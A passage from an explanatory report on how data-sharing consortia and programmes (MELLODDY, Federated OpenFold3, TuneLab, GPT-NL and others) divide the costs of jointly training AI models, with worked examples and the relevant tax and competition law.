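Occasional audits work only if the penalties are large. Under a data-proportional split, A gains 0.92 million by declaring only half its data. If the coalition had a one in ten chance of catching A, it would have to fine A more than 8.3 million, on top of collecting the missing payment, to make the lie unprofitable. That is more than the whole training bill, and A might not agree to it. If the chance were one in two, a fine of just over 0.92 million would be enough.

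## How have real consortia and data programmes paid?

Consortia often announce their budgets and funders but rarely publish the contract that divides the cost. In four of the six programmes in the table, someone other than the data owners paid at least part of the shared cost.

| Programme | Who gave data | Who paid the shared costs | Who gets the model | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
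| MELLODDY, 2019–2022 | Ten drug companies | The EU, up to €8.0 million, and industry | Each company kept its own models | The split among the companies |
| Federated OpenFold3 | Five drug companies | Not public | The five companies | Fees, and who paid for the chips |
| Lilly TuneLab | Biotech firms and Lilly | Lilly offers its models free | Lilly and its partners | How much data a partner owes |
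| GPT-NL | Publishers and public bodies | The Dutch government, €13.5 million | Paying customers, and researchers free of charge | What contributors will earn |
| Cancer AI Alliance | Four US cancer centres | Technology companies, over $40 million | Not public | What the companies get in return |
| OpenAI's free tokens | Business customers | OpenAI | OpenAI, which sells access | What the shared data are worth |

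### MELLODDY: a grant for the common work

In MELLODDY, ten drug companies that normally keep their laboratory results secret from each other used federated learning to train models that predict the effects of small molecules. The data covered more than 20 million molecules and over 40,000 biological tests, according to Tech.eu's *EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery* (2022). The project was part of the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the EU and the European drug industry. Owkin, a French company, coordinated the project. Kubermatic (2019), a software company that took part, lists the other technology members as Substra Foundation, Iktos and the chip maker NVIDIA.

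The MELLODDY project's total cost was €18,410,465, according to the EU project data in Opendata, web and dolomites' *MELLODDY*. The EU contributed at most €8.0 million, or 43%. If the ten drug companies covered the remaining €10.4 million, they paid an average of about €1.04 million each. The rule they used to split the cost isn't public.

The grant and the companies' contributions paid for different things. In the Innovative Medicines Initiative, public cash goes to public partners and companies contribute in kind, according to *EU-Industry Contribution to IMI2* by EFPIA, the drug industry's European trade body. The initiative's successor, IHI, estimates that around half of what industry members contribute is people's time. It also lists small and medium-sized firms among the partners that EU money supports. Owkin, the coordinator, was such a firm when it signed the grant agreement, according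 to the EU's research database, CORDIS. The grant could therefore pay Owkin while the drug companies paid their own staff.

In the three-firm example with the linear curve, a similar grant would cover the server's 1.1 million euros, so the firms would pay only for their own computing, in proportion to their data. In MELLODDY, the companies' contributions probably depended less on data, because a project manager costs a company about the same whether its archive is small or large.

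In its first year, the MELLODDY project set up separate computing infrastructure for each drug company, according to Kubermatic's *Project MELLODDY Meets Its Year One Objective*. Neither the data nor the models had to leave their owners' custody. The partners also planned to offer the technology to the rest of the industry for a fee, so later customers would help pay for the platform without having shared the cost of developing it.

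MELLODDY shows that direct competitors will train together when the public pays a large part of the cost, but not whether the ten companies would have paid the full €18.4 million themselves.

### Federated OpenFold3: the same number of chips for everyone

OpenFold3 is a model that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson started a project to improve it with their own confidential data. Three more drug companies, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda, then joined, as announced in Apheris' *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025). Apheris, a Berlin company, supplies the federated-learning software and handles planning and contracts.

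Each of the five companies trained for close to a month on 16 H100 chips in its own secure environment in Amazon's cloud, according to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*. Every company had to finish each round before the next could start. Apheris chose this method mainly so that all the companies would contribute equally to the model and faster ones wouldn't bias it.

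The companies therefore used equal amounts of computing, though not necessarily equal amounts of data. Each had several thousand protein structures. If one company had 3,000 and another had 6,000, the first would go through its data twice as often in the same number of training steps. The equal allocation of chips resembles an equal split of costs, but Apheris doesn't state whether the companies paid for the chips themselves, or what they paid Apheris.

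The computing was probably affordable for companies of this size. Eighty chips running for 30 days is 57,600 chip-hours, which at an assumed $5 per chip-hour comes to $288,000, or about $58,000 per company. The companies also had to agree on a common data format, pass five separate security reviews and have engineers on hand to fix problems. This work could easily have cost more than the chips, so the 16 chips per company are weak evidence of how the companies split the total cost.

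Waiting for the slowest company also wastes some of the others' computing time. In Apheris's example, one company takes 24 seconds longer than the rest in each round. Over 500 rounds, the other four companies' 64 chips would sit idle for about 3.3 hours, or 213 chip-hours. This is less than 0.4% of the computing, so it would hardly be worth arguing about. A breakdown could waste much more, because all five companies have to stop if one can't continue. A day's delay would waste 1,536 chip-hours at the other four. Apheris therefore made a company wait for the next training cycle if its computers, software or security approvals weren't ready.

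The members own the finished model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. On 1,056 structures kept out of training, the model beat the best public model tested by 10 percentage points on one measure of accuracy and 11 on another. It also did better than any version trained on a single company's data, so all five companies could gain from it, although the published results don't show how much each gained.

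The network now has nine members, who choose which projects to join. In a new project, AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson are training a model to predict how strongly molecules bind to proteins. Together they contribute protein structures, measurements of binding strength and results from large-scale screening. Splitting the cost by data would be hard here, because the companies would first have to decide how many screening results are worth one protein structure. Apheris offers prospective members an overview of the usual commercial terms, including computing and licensing, but doesn't publish prices.

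### TuneLab: a free model in exchange for training

Eli Lilly's TuneLab is closer to data-for-compute. Lilly trained drug-discovery models on its own research data and lets biotech partners use them free of charge in exchange for contributing their data to training, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Forces of Law 2026* (2026). Drug Discovery News' *Eli Lilly's new AI platform could boost biotechs' productivity with a catch* reports that TuneLab started with 18 models and that Lilly made no intellectual-property demands of the partners it selected. The partners train by federated learning, and Lilly combines their updates.

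Lilly values its data at more than $1 billion. Benchling (2026), a software company that now offers the models to its more than 1,300 biotech customers, describes the same figure as research investment. The amount Lilly spent on research may differ from the price the data would sell for, and it doesn't measure how much a particular biotech gains from the models.

Free access makes sense for Lilly because another copy of a model costs very little. Suppose firm A ran the server in the three-firm example and gave B and C the joint model free. On the linear curve, if B and C paid for their own computing, A would spend 4.7 million, the same as if it trained alone, and get a model worth 1.0 million more. If A also paid for B's and C's computing, it would spend 6.0 million and end up 0.3 million worse off than if it trained alone. So it matters who pays for the partners' computing, but it is unclear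 from the public descriptions whether Lilly or its partners do.

Lilly is also a drug company, so a biotech may be improving the models of a future competitor. Federated learning protects the biotech's records, and a third party hosts the platform, according to Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly invites biotechs to use its new AI platform*. Neither measure prevents Lilly from benefiting from the better models. A small biotech might accept this because it could not build comparable models from its own data alone.

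### GPT-NL: a share of future sales

GPT-NL is a Dutch language model that the research organisation TNO is developing with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, which provides computing for Dutch universities. The Dutch government allocated €13.5 million to the project, according to TNO's *GPT‑NL*. The developers trained the model on the national supercomputer, so the publishers that supplied text didn't have to pay for training.

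The news publishers contributing to GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, weren't paid for their text in advance. TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) announced that they would provide archives from more than 30 titles and be paid once the model was released. Together with material from the news agency ANP, the archives came to over 20 billion tokens. Buying the data in advance would have cost millions, which the project couldn't afford, according to slides in Marketing OGZ's *GPT-NL-bouwen aan een soeverein en eerlijk taalmodel voor Nederland* (2025). Data owners instead get 50% of the revenue from commercial licences, and the rest goes towards continuing the project. They can take their share as money or use it to pay for access to the model.

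Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026) points out that the contributors' share of licence revenue may be worth very little. For contributors to receive as much as the government put in, the model would have to earn €27 million in licence revenue after deductions. If it earned €2 million, contributors would share €1 million. Even if the news organisations got all of that, they would receive at most €50 per million tokens.

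How much each contributor gets also depends on what the project counts. Open Future cites an estimate that GPT-NL used fewer than 55 billion Dutch tokens, around 10% of its training data. The news organisations would get about 4% of the money if the project paid in proportion to all tokens, but more than a third if it counted only Dutch text. Open Future describes a formula based on use, and says it is unclear whether individual journalists will be paid.

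GPT-NL's quality is in dispute. In TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), the product manager says it beats older models such as ChatGPT-3 on some tasks, including summarising. Open Future compared published test results and found that a smaller Swiss model, Apertus, did better on all four Dutch tests, including one on summarising. Apertus was also trained on web text whose owners hadn't opted out, while GPT-NL was trained only on data the project had permission to use. The models differ in other ways too, and GPT-NL was tested before its final training. But a weaker model will probably sell fewer licences, so the contributors may have reduced their own income by limiting the project to authorised data.

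A contributor that leaves can't simply withdraw its data, because retraining the model each time would be too expensive. TNO offers two alternatives. Either the developers take steps to keep the contributor's text out of the model's answers, or the contributor keeps receiving payments, which depend on sales, until a new version replaces the model. The same rules apply to every data provider.

Some contributors get influence as well as, or instead of, money. The National Library of the Netherlands supplied out-of-copyright texts and has a seat on the Content Board, which gives data providers a say in the project's future. SURF also asked university libraries for texts from their online collections, but students, researchers and publishers own most of the rights. The copyright group of UKB, the association of Dutch university libraries, advised that the universities couldn't give permission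 for works they didn't own (UKB, 2025). A firm that wants to trade data for compute may likewise find that its customers or suppliers have rights in its records and that it needs their permission.

TNO expected a wider release in the second half of 2026. In November DPG Media, a publisher in the association that supplied the news archives, was testing the model in its newsroom. If the model proves useful there, access could be worth more to a publisher than its share of the revenue.

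### Sponsors and free usage

The Cancer AI Alliance is better described as sponsorship. Its members are Fred Hutch Cancer Center, Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and Johns Hopkins. Fred Hutch coordinates the alliance and secured the initial funding. Its *Sharing AI insights without sharing patient data* (2025) puts technology companies' support at more than $40 million, which appears to include technology and staff expertise. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *MSK and the Cancer AI Alliance (CAIA)* lists the $40 million in funding separately from the technology and expertise, so it is unclear how much was cash.

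The alliance provides computing infrastructure to its members, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Accelerating Innovation in Cancer Care* (2025). Dana-Farber reports that the alliance's supporters include Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Patient data stay at each centre, and nothing in these announcements gives the technology companies a right to use them. The companies may hope to win customers or improve their reputation. The announcements also don't include a formula for dividing any remaining costs among the centres or specify who owns the models.

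OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes a much simpler exchange. Eligible business customers get free use of OpenAI's models if they let the company use their prompts and the models' answers. Customers in the higher usage tiers get up to 1 million free tokens a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones, and those in the lower tiers get a quarter as much. If a request would take a customer over the limit, OpenAI charges for the whole request.

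If the larger models cost $5 per million tokens and the smaller ones $1, the full allowance would be worth $15 a day, or about $5,500 a year. Within each group of models, customers get the same allowance for every token they share, whether it comes from a rare engineering problem or a routine email. OpenAI doesn't have to estimate what each customer's data are worth, but customers with unusually useful data get no more for them.

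Customers can stop sharing at any time, and OpenAI promises 30 days' notice before ending the offer. OpenAI launched the first version in December 2024 and extended it past its planned end in February 2025. The free tokens don't cover training a customer's own model. OpenAI also tells customers not to share confidential or proprietary information, which rules out the records that most firms would bring to a coalition. The offer shows that a company will exchange computing for data on standard terms, but not what it would give for hospital records or drug research.

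### How the cases compare with the three rules

None of the six programmes has published a rule for charging members in proportion to their data. OpenFold3's equal allocation of chips comes closest to an equal split. MELLODDY's companies paid their own costs and shared a subsidised platform, so each company's spending depended more on its own work than on any formula.

TuneLab, GPT-NL and OpenAI each give something different in exchange for data. TuneLab's partners get models they can use immediately. GPT-NL's contributors take more risk, since their payment depends on sales. OpenAI's customers get a fixed allowance with a clear market price, but no share in what OpenAI earns from the improved models. None of the three has a central party that pays for a model the data owners then own together, which would be the best exchange for the data owners.

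We also learn little from these cases about firms that refused. Kuo and colleagues heard in their interviews that projects most often failed during negotiation, and failed negotiations are rarely announced. The companies in MELLODDY and OpenFold3 are all established drug makers, so these projects don't show what happens when one member has nine times as much data as another. Most of the published accounts also come from participants or their suppliers, who have good reason to emphasise success.

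Even a complete set of budgets wouldn't show whether a split was fair. That would require knowing what each member could have done alone, which firms keep confidential because disclosing it would weaken their position in negotiations. A company that paid €1 million for a model worth €10 million to it, for example, has no reason to tell the other members.

### The formula in tax law

Tax law provides a public formula for dividing development costs, although for a different purpose. A multinational group could cut its taxes by letting a subsidiary in a low-tax country own a valuable technology while subsidiaries elsewhere paid to develop it. To prevent this, tax authorities require related companies to divide development costs roughly as independent companies would.

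In the United States, Treasury regulation 1.482-7 covers related companies that choose to share the cost of developing intangible assets such as software. Each company's share of the cost must equal its share of the benefits that the group can reasonably expect:

pᵢ = T × Bᵢ/B,

where Bᵢ is the benefit company i expects and B is the total for all participants. The group can estimate benefits directly, from extra revenue and lower costs, or use a substitute such as sales, units produced or operating profit. If actual benefit shares differ from the forecast by no more than 20% for every participant, the tax authority generally won't treat the forecast as unreliable on that ground.

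If one company brings data or technology that it already had and that should help the project, the others must pay for it separately, at the price an independent company would have charged. In joint training, a firm can therefore pay its full share of the computing and still receive money for its data.

Chapter VIII of the OECD's transfer pricing guidelines covers similar arrangements, known as cost contribution arrangements. Each participant's share of total contributions should match its share of the expected benefits. The guidelines generally measure contributions at their value rather than their cost. A participant that has contributed too little makes a balancing payment to those that have contributed too much.

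Suppose A, B and C expect equal benefits from the joint model and agree that data are worth 0.2 million euros per unit. Their data are then worth 7.2, 1.8 and 0.8 million. Adding the 6.0 million training bill brings total contributions to 15.8 million, so each firm should contribute 5.27 million. A has already contributed more than that in data, so it receives 1.93 million, while B pays 3.47 million and C pays 4.47 million.

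The result depends a lot on how the firms define the benefit. If they count only the improvement over the model each could train alone, the benefits are 1, 8 and 15 million. A would then receive 6.54 million, while B would pay 3.47 million and C 9.08 million. On the squared curve, B and C would do better to leave and train together. Firms can therefore have reason to leave a coalition even when it ties costs to benefits and they agree on the price of data.

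The US and OECD rules bind only related companies, but independent firms can still use the method. A substitute such as sales would be particularly helpful because firms can audit it, whereas C could easily understate what a model is worth to its business. Sales are a poor measure, though, if one firm will use the model in all its products and another in only a few.

Independent firms could also use the OECD's rules for members that join or leave. A new participant makes a buy-in payment for its share of what the others have already developed, and a participant that leaves may receive a buy-out payment for the share it gives up. Without a buy-in, a firm could let the others pay for the difficult first round and join once the model worked. A firm that keeps a permanent copy of the model when it leaves gives up less, so it should receive a smaller buy-out payment or none.

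The US rules require related companies to receive separate rights in what they develop, such as exclusive rights in different countries. This requirement suits a coalition badly, because firms that all want to use the same model everywhere have no reason to divide the rights, and competitors that did so could break competition law.

### Joint development between competitors

EU competition law allows rivals to develop technology together, within limits. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but allows exceptions for those that bring enough benefits to consumers. Regulation 2023/1066 automatically exempts many research and development agreements. Competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25% when they sign. Above that limit, the agreement may still be legal, but the firms have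 to assess whether it meets the general conditions for an exception.

The regulation also limits how a coalition can reward its members. All parties must have full access to the final results for further research and commercial use, with some exceptions, such as for universities. A scheme that gives small contributors a weaker model could therefore lose the automatic exemption. The coalition can charge members for access if the price isn't so high that it prevents them from using the results, so side payments are easier to fit within the regulation than deliberately weaker models.

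Whatever their market share, firms lose the exemption if they agree to fix prices to customers or, in most cases, to limit sales. They also lose it if they prohibit each other from doing their own research in the same field after the project ends. A coalition that wanted to keep its members for the next round would therefore have to offer them good terms.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts weigh a qualifying joint venture's benefits against its harm to competition rather than treating it as automatically illegal. If the firms notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing, anyone who sues them successfully can generally recover only actual damages, not the usual triple damages. The two agencies withdrew their general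 guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, so firms now have to rely more on the law and past cases.

The US act doesn't protect exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales that the project doesn't reasonably need. The taxi companies in Tsoy and Konstantinov's example could have a good reason to share the times and places of past trips to schedule drivers, but would find it much harder to justify sharing their planned fares. Federated learning keeps the fare records on each company's own computers, but a joint model that recommended fares to every company could still lead them to charge similar prices.
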